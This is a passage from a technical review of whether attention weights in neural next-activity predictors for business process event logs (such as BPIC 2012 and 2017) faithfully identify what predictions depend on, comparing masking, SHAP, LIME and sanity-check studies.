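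| What is new in the test prefix | LSTM, training | LSTM, test | MPPN, training | MPPN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of parallel activities, predicting after they finish | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Order of parallel activities, predicting among them | 55.8% | 53.2% | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| Number of repetitions, predicting after a loop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| An unknown activity | 88.5% | 75.0% | 99.8% | 56.1% |
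| An unknown resource | 88.3% | 88.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| An unknown price | 54.2% | 55.2% | 98.1% | 91.9% |

The accuracies of around 50% in the second row understate the predictor's performance. Several next steps are equally valid among parallel activities, but accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if the predictor's first choice comes next. In a simpler version of that scenario, four activities could follow one of the unseen prefixes. The LSTM gave them probabilities of 0.22, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.24, and almost nothing to the rest, which is close to what a sound predictor should do.

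Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that these models generalise well in almost all scenarios. The exceptions mostly involve values absent from training. When they combined unknown activities, resources and prices in one process, the MPPN's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 57.0%.

An LSTM and an MPPN were trained on the earlier half of the BPIC 2012 cases and tested on the later half. The LSTM's accuracy was 84.6% on all test prefixes and 81.5% on those that had not occurred in training. The accuracy of the MPPN, which also uses event attributes, fell from 83.1% to 72.2%. The LSTM therefore does more than look up whole prefixes. However, a rule that uses only the last activity could also predict from an unseen prefix, so the 81.5% would be more informative if compared with that rule's accuracy on the same prefixes.

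These results seem to contradict those of Peeperkorn and colleagues. Pfeiffer and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two abilities: predicting the next step from a new prefix, and generating a whole new variant. They suggest that the networks have the first and lack the second. But the networks generate a case by predicting one step at a time. In the first parallel process, the correct probability of the order abcde is

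$$\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 1 = \frac{1}{120}$$

If a network almost never generates that order, at least one of its next-step probabilities must be far too low.

What the researchers withheld from training may explain more. For predictions among parallel activities, Pfeiffer and colleagues removed the test prefixes and all their continuations, so the training data contained no evidence against any valid next step. Peeperkorn and colleagues kept the prefix abc but removed one of its two continuations. On this reading, the networks readily extend a pattern to prefixes where the log has no evidence either way, but they need strong regularisation to extend it where the log contains evidence against it.

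The good result for unknown resources in the simulation may not carry over to the loan log. Resource codes in the simulation were random and had no bearing on the next step, so the network had no shortcut to learn. Code 112 in the loan log does offer a shortcut, so a predictor could pass the simulated test and still rely on that code.

### Transformers against simple rules

Tests of behaviour matter most here for transformers, because they contain the attention weights at issue. In the master's thesis *Enhancing the Reliability of Model Evaluations in Predictive Process Monitoring*, van Rooijen (2025) retested published predictors, including ProcessTransformer, a transformer for event logs. Van Rooijen removed cases that would have biased the results and split the logs strictly by time. ProcessTransformer's simplest serious competitor was a rule that finds the training prefix that needs the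 fewest edits to match the new one, and predicts what followed that training prefix.

ProcessTransformer beat this rule by more than six percentage points on only two of eight logs, both from the Dutch bank. It scored 83.6% against the rule's 62.9% on BPIC 2012, and 87.6% against 73.8% on BPIC 2017. So on the loan data, the transformer had learned something that copying from a similar case does not provide. Its lead might be smaller against a better version of the rule, since van Rooijen used a random search that can miss the closest prefix.

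On the helpdesk log, the transformer's F1 score was 0.28, against the 0.82 its developers reported. On BPIC 2012 it was 0.80, close to the reported 0.83. Part of the helpdesk gap comes from leaving out the shortest prefixes, which another predictor in the comparison could not process. With those prefixes included, the transformer's score was about 0.44. The other predictor, which is not a transformer, had the best accuracy on the helpdesk log, but van Rooijen found that its advantage came from prefixes that also appeared in the training data.

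Researchers still study simple predictors. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) compares a simple rule with an LSTM, a transformer and a large language model, and *Promoting Simple Agents* (2026) studies n-gram models, which use only the last few activities. An n-gram model with a window of two activities makes the same prediction after AB as after AAAB. It can therefore handle a loop of any length without having learned anything about loops, but it can never learn a choice that depends on an event far back in the case. A model can score well on generalisation because it ignores earlier events, so a test should include dependencies that a short memory would miss.

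### Adding the rules afterwards

If training doesn't guarantee that a network follows the process, developers can impose the process on its output. Donadello, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Driven Modulation of Neural Networks with Attention Mechanism for Next Activity Prediction*, did this with a transformer that predicts the rest of a case. Their program extends several candidate sequences step by step and keeps the best. When it adds activity $a$ to a sequence $\sigma$, the new score is

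$$\text{score}(\langle \sigma, a \rangle) = \text{score}(\sigma) \cdot NN(\sigma, a)^{1-w} \cdot C(\langle \sigma, a \rangle)^{w}$$

where $NN$ is the network's probability for the activity, $C$ measures from 0 to 1 how well the extended sequence fits a process model, and $w$ sets the influence of that model. Suppose the network gives one step a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, while their fit is 0.5 and 1. With $w = 0.5$, the first step wins by 0.63 to 0.45. With $w = 0.8$, the second wins by 0.72 to 0.55.

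Donadello and colleagues measured how similar the predicted sequences were to the real ones, with 1 meaning identical. Using the process model raised average similarity from 0.540 to 0.814 on a synthetic log. It rose from 0.119 to 0.481 on BPIC 2012, but only from 0.229 to 0.233 on a log of traffic fines. If the network gives the correct continuation almost no probability, a good fit with the process model can't make up for that.

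These gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a bank should expect. For the real logs, Donadello and colleagues extracted the process model from the test cases themselves. They had chosen those cases because the network would tend to predict a more common continuation. They also reported the best result over many values of $w$. A bank would have to write down its rules beforehand and choose $w$ without knowing the answers.

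The method can also make a system sounder than the network inside it, because the rules act after the network has computed its probabilities. For any given prefix, the attention weights are the same with or without the rules, so checking them could not detect the improvement.

### What a behavioural test leaves open

A full test of this kind requires a known process, so the clearest results come from simulations. Real logs allow partial tests. For example, the four events that record an approval in the loan log appear in random order. A researcher could withhold some of the 24 possible orders from training and see whether the predictor accepts them. This would test memorisation on real data, although only on a quirk of how the bank's software records events.

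A predictor can also pass one test and still have faults that the test doesn't detect. Peeperkorn and colleagues used only activities, so their measures cannot show whether a predictor relies on an employee's code. Leaked information is even harder to detect, because it is usually present in the test cases too and makes the predictions look better. Someone has to suspect a particular fault before designing a test for it, and an explanation, even an unreliable one, is a reasonable source of suspicions.

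A researcher also cannot tell from a poor score what caused it. A generalisation score of 0.04 might come from memorising, from an input that was too long or from a training log that made the sequence look impossible. To find out which, the researcher has to change one of these at a time and retrain, or look inside the network.

The networks that Peeperkorn and colleagues tested had no attention layer, so their study doesn't show that attention weights can match the process while the predictor fails. The studies of attention-based predictors described so far each cover only half of the comparison. Van Rooijen and Donadello and colleagues measured what their transformers predict, while Wickramanayake and colleagues compared weights with the process but used a test on which memorising raises the score. A direct experiment would add attention to Peeperkorn and colleagues' design and train one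 network for accuracy and another with strong regularisation. If only one reproduced the withheld sequences, a researcher could check whether their attention weights differed.

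## Whether the weights identify the events a process prediction depends on

If attention weights are faithful, changing a heavily weighted event should change the prediction more than changing a lightly weighted one. Most tests of this come from language processing, but a few studies have used event logs. Their results range from close agreement between the weights and the measured effects to no agreement. Some of that variation comes from the tests themselves.

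### Masking an event and masking its weights

Käppel and colleagues wanted to build explanations from the attention weights of a process transformer. They first ran two experiments to check whether the weights were worth using. They used eight logs: BPIC 2012, three extracts from it, two IT support logs, a helpdesk log and a hospital log of sepsis patients. Their predictor received only activity names.

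The first experiment adapts Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-weights test. For each log, Käppel and colleagues trained five ordinary networks from different random starting values, and five more with the attention parameters frozen at uniform values. They measured how much the attention weights and the predictions differed between the two kinds of network. Very different weights with nearly identical predictions would have counted against trusting the attention weights. They report good results for the loan log's work items, the helpdesk log and the sepsis log. On the full loan log the weights differed more, but the predictions clearly differed too, so they concluded that the weights could be trusted there as well.

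It is unclear whether the weights caused those differences. Wiegreffe and Pinter made the weights equal and let the rest of the network learn. Käppel and colleagues also list the value and output matrices as frozen, and these determine what information the network takes from each event. If every entry in the value matrix is the same number, all the components of an event's value vector are equal, and the attention layer can pass on only one number about that event. The predictions could change for that reason alone. Freezing only the query matrix, at zero, would have made all the weights equal without restricting the information taken from each event.

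In the second experiment, Käppel and colleagues removed each event of every test prefix in two ways. In one, they replaced the event with a padding symbol, which marks an empty place. In the other, they left the event in the prefix but set its row and column to zero in every head's attention matrix. The two predictions were almost identical, with small deviations on the helpdesk log. They concluded that individual attention values matter and can serve as an explanation.

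Much of this agreement follows from the architecture. The network has a single attention layer, whose output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight on event $j$ and $v_j$ is its value vector. Setting column $j$ to zero removes the event from every position's sum, and setting row $j$ to zero blanks the output at the event's own position. The event then has almost no way to influence the prediction, much as if it were missing from the prefix.

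The agreement need not be exact, because transformers usually also carry each event's vector past the attention layer unchanged, and the padding symbol can have its own effect. The experiment shows that these differences matter little here. It doesn't show that a larger weight means a more important event, because masking removes the product $a_{ij}v_j$, and the weight is only one factor in it.

The comparison also leaves out the original prediction. If a prefix contains redundant follow-up calls, masking one of them in either the prefix or the weights leaves the prediction unchanged, so the two masked predictions are identical. That match counts in favour of attention even though the call did not affect the prediction. Testing the size of the weights would require comparing each weight with how much masking changes the original prediction.

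### Drawing a process map from attention

Käppel and colleagues then wrote two programs that turn attention weights into a graph of the process. One of them, the Backward Explainer, makes random changes to a prefix and keeps the versions that leave the prediction nearly the same. It totals the attention on each activity across these versions and counts an activity as relevant if its total is above a threshold. It then draws an arrow from each relevant activity to each likely next activity and combines the arrows from all prefixes into one graph.

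A pruning step then removes shortcuts. Suppose the prefix ends with a follow-up call, and the program has drawn arrows from O_SENT to the call, from the call to O_SENT_BACK, and directly from O_SENT to O_SENT_BACK. The program deletes the direct arrow. Käppel and colleagues do this because such shortcuts probably don't occur in the real process. But the deleted arrow may be the one that showed what the prediction depended on. Pruning also makes the graph look more like a process map, so a match between the two would partly result from the pruning.

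The Attention Exploration Explainer identifies relevant events in the same way but draws arrows only after processing every prefix. It masks different subsets of the relevant events, and separately masks everything outside those subsets. If masking an activity leaves the prediction unchanged, the activity's score falls by an amount that depends on its attention. If the prediction changes, the score rises. The explainer therefore combines attention with interventions, so its results can't be attributed to attention alone.

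The table gives the averages across the logs:

| Measure | Backward | Attention Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Continuity | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Contrastivity | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Correctness is the most relevant measure here. Käppel and colleagues masked one activity at a time and calculated the correlation between its importance to the predictor and its importance to the explainer. They could not compute a value for the Backward Explainer on one of the IT logs. On the other seven logs, the Backward Explainer, which relies more on attention alone, did somewhat better, with an average 0.09 higher than the Attention Exploration Explainer's 0.61. Käppel and colleagues give the difference as 0.01 and call the two nearly identical, but that figure comes from counting the missing value as zero.

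Completeness measures how well the arrows reproduce the transformer's own predictions. On the full loan log, completeness was only 0.06 for the Backward Explainer and 0.07 for the other program. Käppel and colleagues found that the arrows were often right but many were missing.

Continuity is high when similar inputs get similar explanations, and contrastivity is high when dissimilar inputs get different ones. A program that always printed the same graph would score 1 for continuity and 0 for contrastivity, and the Attention Exploration Explainer comes close to those scores. Käppel and colleagues attribute the low contrastivity to the predictor, which they say has learned only the most frequent paths and gives a "standard" prediction even when a prefix changes strongly.

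This finding weakens their conclusion that attention is a reliable basis for explanations. When the predictor gives its standard answer regardless of what happened earlier in the case, the answer doesn't depend on any earlier event that the weights could identify. But the softmax still makes the weights sum to one, so some event will have the largest weight, and an expert may well approve of it. Standard answers could also explain part of the agreement in the masking experiment, since both kinds of masking could lead to the same one.

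Still, a correlation of 0.70 would be surprising if the weights were arbitrary. Summed attention seems to indicate roughly which activities affect this predictor, but it doesn't show when the earlier events have no effect.

### Weights on the fields of an event

Spaeh and colleagues tested the size of the weights more directly, using the Traceformer, a predictor they built at Celonis. In this model, a separate attention component first distributes weights over the data fields of each event, such as the employee who handled it or the customer's credit score. The transformer layers then distribute weights over past events, as in other process transformers. The experiments concern the weights on fields.

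They first compared the average weight on each field with its mutual information with the next activity. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $X$ is the value of a field and $Y$ is the next activity. Their mutual information is zero if the two are independent. Across four logs, the rank correlation between attention and mutual information ranged from 0.37 to 0.63. Spaeh and colleagues also report that the five most informative fields on BPIC 2012 were the five with the most attention, but this is necessarily true because that log has only five fields.

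Mutual information is a property of the log, so these correlations show that the weights tend to favour useful fields, but not that the predictor relies on those fields. To test whether it does, Spaeh and colleagues changed the inputs. In one case from the 2017 loan offers, the predictor put 95% of the field weight on the credit score and predicted with a probability of 1.00 that the offer would be accepted. When they replaced only the credit score with one from another case, that probability fell to zero and the prediction changed to a refusal.

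They repeated this at 48 high-confidence predictions per log, replacing one field at a time and recording how far the probability of the original prediction fell:

| Log | Fields | Most weighted field had the largest effect | Expected by chance | Average fall when replacing that field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC 2012 | 5 | 94% | 20% | 0.79 |
| BPIC 2017, offers | 12 | 83% | 8.3% | 0.34 |

Replacing a field whose weight was moderate had no measurable effect. The agreement was weaker but still above chance on two logs of building permits, where the fields add little to the predictions.

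This is the best evidence so far that large weights in a process predictor can identify what a prediction depends on. Values taken from other cases are more realistic than padding symbols, although the resulting combination of fields may still be unusual. But the comparison with chance may make the weights look more informative than they are. If the credit score dominates nearly every prediction on the offers log, a rule that always named the credit score would do as well as attention. Comparing attention with the best fixed choice of field would show whether the weights also identify the right field when it varies from case to case.

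The result for BPIC 2012 also shows why retraining is a poor test of reliance, since a new predictor can do without information that the original depends on heavily. Replacing the most heavily weighted field lowered the original's predicted probability by 0.79 on average, but when Spaeh and colleagues trained a new predictor without any of these fields, it was only 1.9 percentage points less accurate.

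### What a low weight means

The activity name had the highest mutual information of any field, but it received less attention than it would have if the weights had been equal. The architecture explains this. The model combines the weighted fields of event $t$ into a vector $s_t$ and then forms the event's full vector as

$$z_t = W_z\,[\,s_t;\; e^a(a_t);\; e^\Delta(\Delta_t)\,] + b_z$$

The semicolons mean that the model joins the three vectors end to end. The vector $e^a(a_t)$ represents the activity, and $e^\Delta(\Delta_t)$ represents the time since the previous event. The activity therefore reaches the rest of the network without passing through the attention on fields, so giving it weight there would add little. A reader who looked only at the field weights might conclude that the predictor nearly ignores activities.

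A low attention weight on a past event shows only that the layer takes little information directly from that event's position. For example, an earlier layer may already have copied information about O_SENT into the position of the follow-up call. The last layer can then use that information while putting little weight on O_SENT itself. An expert who expected a high weight on O_SENT would see a mismatch even though the prediction depends on the offer.

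Spaeh and colleagues report that on three logs with long traces, the transformer puts 47% to 59% of its weight on events at least four positions back. They take this as confirmation that the model uses more than the latest steps, but equal weights would produce a similar figure. At the twelfth event of a case, for example, eight of the twelve available positions are at least four steps back, so equal weights would put 67% of the total there. Replacing those earlier events would show whether the predictions depend on them, but Spaeh and colleagues did not run this kind of intervention.

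### A less favourable comparison

Attention did worse in a study of models that predict how a case will end. *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction* (Stevens and De Smedt, 2022) compared seven kinds of model on thirteen logs of hospital care, building permits and manufacturing. It used SHAP to explain two tree-based models, XGBoost and random forests, and attention weights to explain an LSTM and a convolutional network.

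To measure how much a model depends on an attribute, Stevens and De Smedt replaced the attribute's values with random ones and recorded how much the prediction error rose. They then calculated the rank correlation between this increase and the explanation's ranking of the attributes. The correlation was higher for SHAP with XGBoost than for attention with the LSTM on nine of the thirteen logs, and higher for SHAP with random forests than for attention with the LSTM on ten. The convolutional network did worst. On the permit log of one municipality, its correlation was −0.07, compared with 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.45 for XGBoost and 0.34 for random forests. Stevens and De Smedt conclude that attention values are less faithful than SHAP values, which they find counterintuitive because attention contributes to the prediction.

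The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because the models differ as well. The tree-based models on the permit log had 389 attributes to rank, many of them counts and averages calculated from the events, while the neural networks had 29. Applying SHAP and attention to the same LSTM would be a fairer comparison.

Randomising all the activities in the permit log changed about 90% of the tree-based models' predictions but almost none of the LSTM's. This is puzzling because the LSTM predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.90. Stevens and De Smedt counted only changes in the predicted class, so the probabilities may have moved without crossing the threshold. But if the prediction error also barely changed, the ranking based on that error would be mostly noise, and even a perfect explanation would correlate poorly with the ranking.

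They consider it a problem that the networks use all the activity and event attributes but hardly respond when these change. This resembles the standard predictions that Käppel and colleagues found in their transformer. In both studies, the attention weights did not show how little the inputs mattered.

### Methods that measure effects without attention

Other researchers don't use attention weights to explain a predictor, even when it has them. In *PROPHET*, Pasquadibisceglie, Scaringi and colleagues built a next-activity predictor from graph attention layers but explained its predictions with a modified version of GNNExplainer, an algorithm that looks for the parts of a graph that most influenced a prediction.

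LIME and SHAP are the most common alternatives. Whereas LIME fits a simple formula, SHAP estimates how much each input adds to the prediction, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, tested both on XGBoost models that predict case outcomes in manufacturing, sepsis treatment and the 2012 loan process. They generated ten explanations for each case and took the 10% of features that appeared most often among the important ones. They then replaced the values of these features with values outside the range that the explanation had identified as influential, and calculated

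$$F = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x' \in X'} \frac{|Y(x) - Y(x')|}{Y(x)}$$

where $Y(x)$ is the probability of the original prediction and $X'$ is the set of altered inputs. A score of 0.5 means that the probability changed by half its original value on average. The scores ranged from roughly 0.26 to 0.56, which Velmurugan and colleagues call low to moderate. SHAP usually scored slightly higher than LIME.

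These scores are hard to judge without knowing the effect of changing the same number of random features. A model that relies a little on each of many features would also score low, even if the explanation ranked them perfectly. The study does clearly show that consistent explanations are not necessarily faithful. SHAP gave the same top ten features every time, while LIME's stability fell as low as 0.20 (1 means identical choices), yet their fidelity was similar.

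*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests LIME and SHAP outside process prediction, on a model whose true feature importances are known. LIME's ten most important features included only about six of the true top ten. SHAP came closer to the true ranking, and its agreement with that ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.87 (Kendall's τ) as the number of samples increased from 25 to 500.

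#### Grouping related events

Changing one event at a time can miss the importance of several similar events, such as repeated calls. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, apply SHAP to segments of a trace instead. They give each step from activity $a$ to activity $b$ a score of $-\log T(a,b)$, where $T(a,b)$ is how often $b$ follows $a$ in the log. They then divide the trace to minimise the total score within segments plus a penalty $\beta$ for each division. Dividing at a step removes that step's score and adds $\beta$, so they divide wherever $T(a,b)$ is below $e^{-\beta}$, which is about 14% when $\beta = 2$.

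On simulated loan cases with known changes of phase, the program found the boundaries with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.87. This tests the segments, not the explanations. For the explanations, Sahatova and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict whether applications in BPIC 2017 would be accepted or cancelled. They replaced the most important 40% of each prefix with average values, then did the same with the less important remainder, and measured the relative change in the model's score:

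| Predicted outcome | Explanation by | Change from important part | Change from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Single events | 0.83 | 0.005 |
| Cancelled | Segments | 0.77 | 0.008 |
| Accepted | Single events | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Accepted | Segments | 1.28 | 0.23 |

Sahatova and colleagues conclude that explanations by single events are slightly more faithful than explanations by segments. That is true for predicted cancellations, but for predicted acceptances, segments separated the important part from the rest better. Relative changes are large for acceptances because the original scores are close to zero, so comparing the two methods within an outcome is safer than comparing the outcomes with each other.

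The segments also showed that repeated offers pushed the predictions towards cancellation, which an analyst could use. However, the program draws segment boundaries from the log's transition frequencies, so a resemblance between the segments and the phases of the process doesn't show that the LSTM has learned those phases. Only the segments' measured effects on its predictions are evidence about the LSTM.

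#### Using realistic alternatives

Replacing events with averages can also produce cases that could never happen. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, try to avoid this by comparing each case with realistic alternatives. They train an LSTM to generate traces similar to the one they want to explain, add 100 of these to the training log, and look for traces that lead to a different prediction. In each such trace, they find the shortest prefix after which every matching trace in the data gets the new prediction. The set $S$ of events that differ up to that point is a candidate cause. If no smaller set also changes the prediction, each event in it gets a responsibility score of at least

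$$\frac{1}{1+|S|}$$

Suppose a model predicts after two unanswered calls that a loan offer will be cancelled, and either call alone would be enough for this prediction. Removing one call doesn't change the prediction, so both calls would look irrelevant in a test that removes one event at a time. Changing both calls can change the prediction, which gives each call a responsibility of 1/3.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on 22 outcome-prediction tasks, using XGBoost and a simple neural network. For the neural network, it gave more consistent explanations than LIME and SHAP on 13 of the tasks. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 tasks. In the three tasks from BPIC 2012, between 17% and 27% of a trace's events were enough to determine the neural network's prediction, compared with 37% to 61% when LIME ranked the events. The method took 12 to 27 seconds per case on these tasks, compared with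 about two seconds for LIME.

"Enough" here means that every case in the data with the same events at those positions received the same prediction. This condition is easy to meet when almost every case is unique. In one permit log, 753 cases have 752 different sequences, so a few unusual events may single out one case. LIME needed many more events on the same test, so the new method produces shorter explanations, but a shorter explanation is not necessarily faithful. Yaacov and colleagues leave a comparison with known correct explanations to future work. Their trace generator is also an LSTM trained on the log, so it may seldom produce sequences that the process permits but the log lacks, as Peeperkorn and colleagues found for similar networks.

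#### Training a predictor to explain itself

Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, make the explanation part of the training. Their LSTM predicts the next activity and also selects a set $S$ of input values that should be sufficient for that prediction. This means that if the values in $S$ stay fixed and the others vary, the predicted activity remains the same with at least some chosen probability $\delta$:

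$$\Pr\big[\hat y(z) = \hat y(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big] \geq \delta$$

During training, the network runs twice on each prefix. The first run produces the prediction and the selected values. The program then replaces all the other values with random ones and runs the network again. Training penalises the network for wrong predictions, for predicting a different activity on the second run, and for selecting too many values.

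The table compares this network with an ordinary LSTM explained by Anchors, an existing method that searches for sufficient sets after training. The figures for the self-explaining network come from the version with less pressure to keep explanations short:

| Log | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, self-explaining | Sufficient, Anchors | Sufficient, self-explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk | 67% | 73% | 16% | 74% |
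| BPIC 2012, completed work items | 78% | 77% | 4% | 64% |
| BPIC 2013, incidents | 69% | 69% | 2% | 61% |
| BPIC 2017, offers | 76% | 71% | 9% | 81% |

Bassan and colleagues gave Anchors ten minutes to explain each prediction and counted a failure if it found no explanation in that time. It failed on most predictions in the work-item and incident logs. The self-explaining network took at most about five milliseconds. On the helpdesk log, favoring short explanations more strongly raised accuracy to 80% but reduced the share of sufficient explanations to 41%.

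Even after training for this purpose, between a fifth and two fifths of the explanations were not sufficient. They were also not always short, averaging 103 input values on the work-item log, although that count includes event numbers and padding.

A set of values can also be sufficient for a prediction that does not depend on them. If the predictor makes the same prediction for every input, any set is sufficient, even an empty one. A sufficient set can also include values that make no difference, as long as the rest are enough. To test whether the prediction depends on the selected values, one would have to change them as well as those outside the set.

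## Whether an unsound predictor would show the same match

Suppose a loan predictor passes the tests of reliance, and replacing its most heavily weighted event changes its predictions the most. Even then, a match with the known process is evidence that the predictor is sound only if sound predictors produce matches more often than unsound ones. A network that has memorised sequences may well rely on the same events as a sound predictor.

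The likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. It divides the probability of a match for a sound predictor by the probability of a match for an unsound one:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(\text{match} \mid \text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{match} \mid \text{unsound})}$$

Multiplying the odds that the predictor is sound before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the attention patterns don't match the process flow, the ratio uses the probabilities of a mismatch instead. The table starts from even odds and uses invented match rates.

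| Match rate, sound | Match rate, unsound | Ratio for a match | Probability of soundness after a match | Ratio for a mismatch | Probability of soundness after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

Sound predictors match equally often in both rows, so a match is stronger evidence in one row than the other only because unsound predictors match at different rates. Showing that an accurate model's weights match the process gives evidence only about the numerator, which is how often sound predictors match. When most unsound predictors also match, a match raises the probability that a predictor is sound by three percentage points, and a mismatch lowers it by seventeen.

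Repeated matches from one network are rarely independent, so they usually add less evidence than independent matches would. If the network always puts its largest weight on the latest event, ten matches may all have that same cause. Ten independent matches, each with a ratio of 1.125, would multiply the odds by 3.2 and raise the probability of soundness to 0.76.

### How matches arise cheaply

In a largely sequential process, the latest event narrows down the next step more than any other event, so an expert will nearly always count it as relevant. A rule that uses only the latest event and ignores the rest of the case would therefore almost always pass the check. A large weight on an earlier event is better evidence that the predictor is sound. If a loan case has had four follow-up calls, for example, a preference for recent events can't explain a large weight on the O_SENT event before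 them.

Adding up the attention weights each event receives across all positions can favour early events. In a transformer where each event draws only on itself and earlier events, every position can draw on the first event, but only the last position can draw on the last event. If each position spreads its attention equally over the events available to it, the totals for a prefix of five events are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20. The first event gets 46% of the attention and the last gets 4%. An expert who thinks that the initial application matters would see a match even if the network had learned nothing.

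Frequent activities have a similar advantage when researchers total the attention by activity. If four of the ten events in a prefix are follow-up calls, equal weights give calls 40% of the total, and an expert would expect calls to matter at that stage. *Feature salience* (2026) reports a related problem: explanations follow how much a feature stands out, not how informative it is for the task.

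The probability of a chance match also depends on the length of the expert's list and on what the researcher counts as a match. If an expert marks three of a prefix's eight events as sensible, a randomly chosen top event is on the list with probability 3/8, or 0.375. The probability rises to 0.64 if the researcher accepts a match when either of the top two events is on the list, and falls to 0.11 if both have to be.

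A match is even easier to find when researchers choose examples after seeing the weights. If random weights have a 0.375 chance of matching at each of five independent decision points, they produce at least one match 90% of the time. A researcher who examines all five and publishes the most convincing one will therefore usually have a match to report. The same applies to choosing among a transformer's layers and heads. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, guards against this by not basing any main result on a layer chosen after seeing the scores and by labeling its best-layer results as descriptive.

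### When the design already contains the process

Some models have the process built into the network, so part of the match between their attention patterns and the process flow comes from the design. *Graph Grounded Cross Attention Transformer Neural Network* describes a model that generates whole cases from a start time and a length. Before training, a program draws a graph with an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever directly followed the first in the training log. Each arrow is labelled with the number of times this happened and the typical delay.

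The first attention component, the graph encoder, can put weight only on the arrows of the process graph, so all of its attention falls on transitions that occurred, whatever the network has learned. In the main version of the model, the encoder starts from random activity vectors and stays frozen while the other parts train. Its attention weights therefore seem to be those of an untrained network confined to the process graph, and they would still look reasonable when compared with a process map.

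Other versions trained the encoder. Its attention then shifted visibly from some transitions to others, but the quality of the generated cases barely changed. On the helpdesk log, 89.69% of the generated activities were correct with the frozen encoder and 89.74% with one trained from the start. The paper concludes that the graph provides a stable foundation. The result also means that nobody could predict how well the model would perform from its attention to particular transitions.

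The weights in a later component, cross-attention, do not have to match the process, because each position in the sequence distributes weight over all the activities in the graph, including those that could not come next. Allowed next steps received more weight than all other activities together throughout the cases in a log of IT incidents, but less throughout those in a log of travel reimbursements.

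The paper interprets the attention pattern on the incident log as direct alignment with the process, and the pattern on the travel log as "distributed structural conditioning". The second interpretation may be fair, since the designers did not intend cross-attention to filter out forbidden steps. But if the paper counts both patterns as signs that the graph is working, neither can be evidence for it, because a check that every possible result would pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.

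The difference between the logs may also arise simply because allowed steps make up a larger share of the activities in one log than in the other. The travel log has 29 activities. If five of them can follow the current one, equal weights would put only 17% of the attention on allowed steps. The incident log has 13 activities, and if nine can follow, equal weights would put 69% there. The five and nine are invented, but the real numbers are easy to count, and the attention on allowed steps means little without them.

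Of two examples in the paper, the one with the closer match had the worse prediction. In a travel case that the model generated perfectly, cross-attention was spread over a broad range of activities. In a sepsis case where the model made several errors, cross-attention was higher for the activities that really occurred. Two cases are too few to establish a tendency.

A search program uses the graph again at the end, to pick the best sequence that follows the arrows. In cases generated for the 2017 loan log, the network's first choice was a step that the graph doesn't allow after the preceding activity at 34,879 of 121,830 positions (29%), and the program replaced every one. The comparison uses the preceding activity after correction, so some of those choices might have fitted the network's own uncorrected sequence. Even so, the finished cases follow the graph because the program enforces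 it, so their match with the graph is no evidence about the network.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A researcher can find out how much of a match comes from the architecture and the input by applying the same check to a network that has learned nothing. This idea became well known through research on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a useful map has to depend on the network's parameters, since these hold everything it learned in training.

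One test compared attribution maps before and after replacing the trained parameters with random ones, either layer by layer until all were random or in one layer at a time. A second test, described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), used a network trained on images with shuffled labels. Some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that hardly depended on the parameters or the labels, so those maps could look convincing without revealing anything the network had learned.

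Later work found faults in the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, criticised randomising from the output layer downwards. Hedström and colleagues (2024) explain that this leaves the lower layers intact, and they still shape the map, so it never becomes truly random. They add that some similarity measures favour noisy methods, because noise makes two maps look different whether or not the method responds to the parameters.

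Attention weights would easily pass the original test, because randising the network's parameters almost always changes them. But the changed weights can still match the known process flow. If the largest weight stays on the latest event after randomisation, an expert will approve of the untrained network as well. For a process predictor, the test should therefore compare the match rates of the trained and randomised networks, not their weights.

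*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to most methods for explaining neural networks. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that plausible explanations of random neural networks are the same mistake. They attribute it largely to asking questions that the available evidence can't settle, because several incompatible explanations fit it equally well.

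Their remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher calculates a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network and the same score for $B$ randomised ones, and then computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

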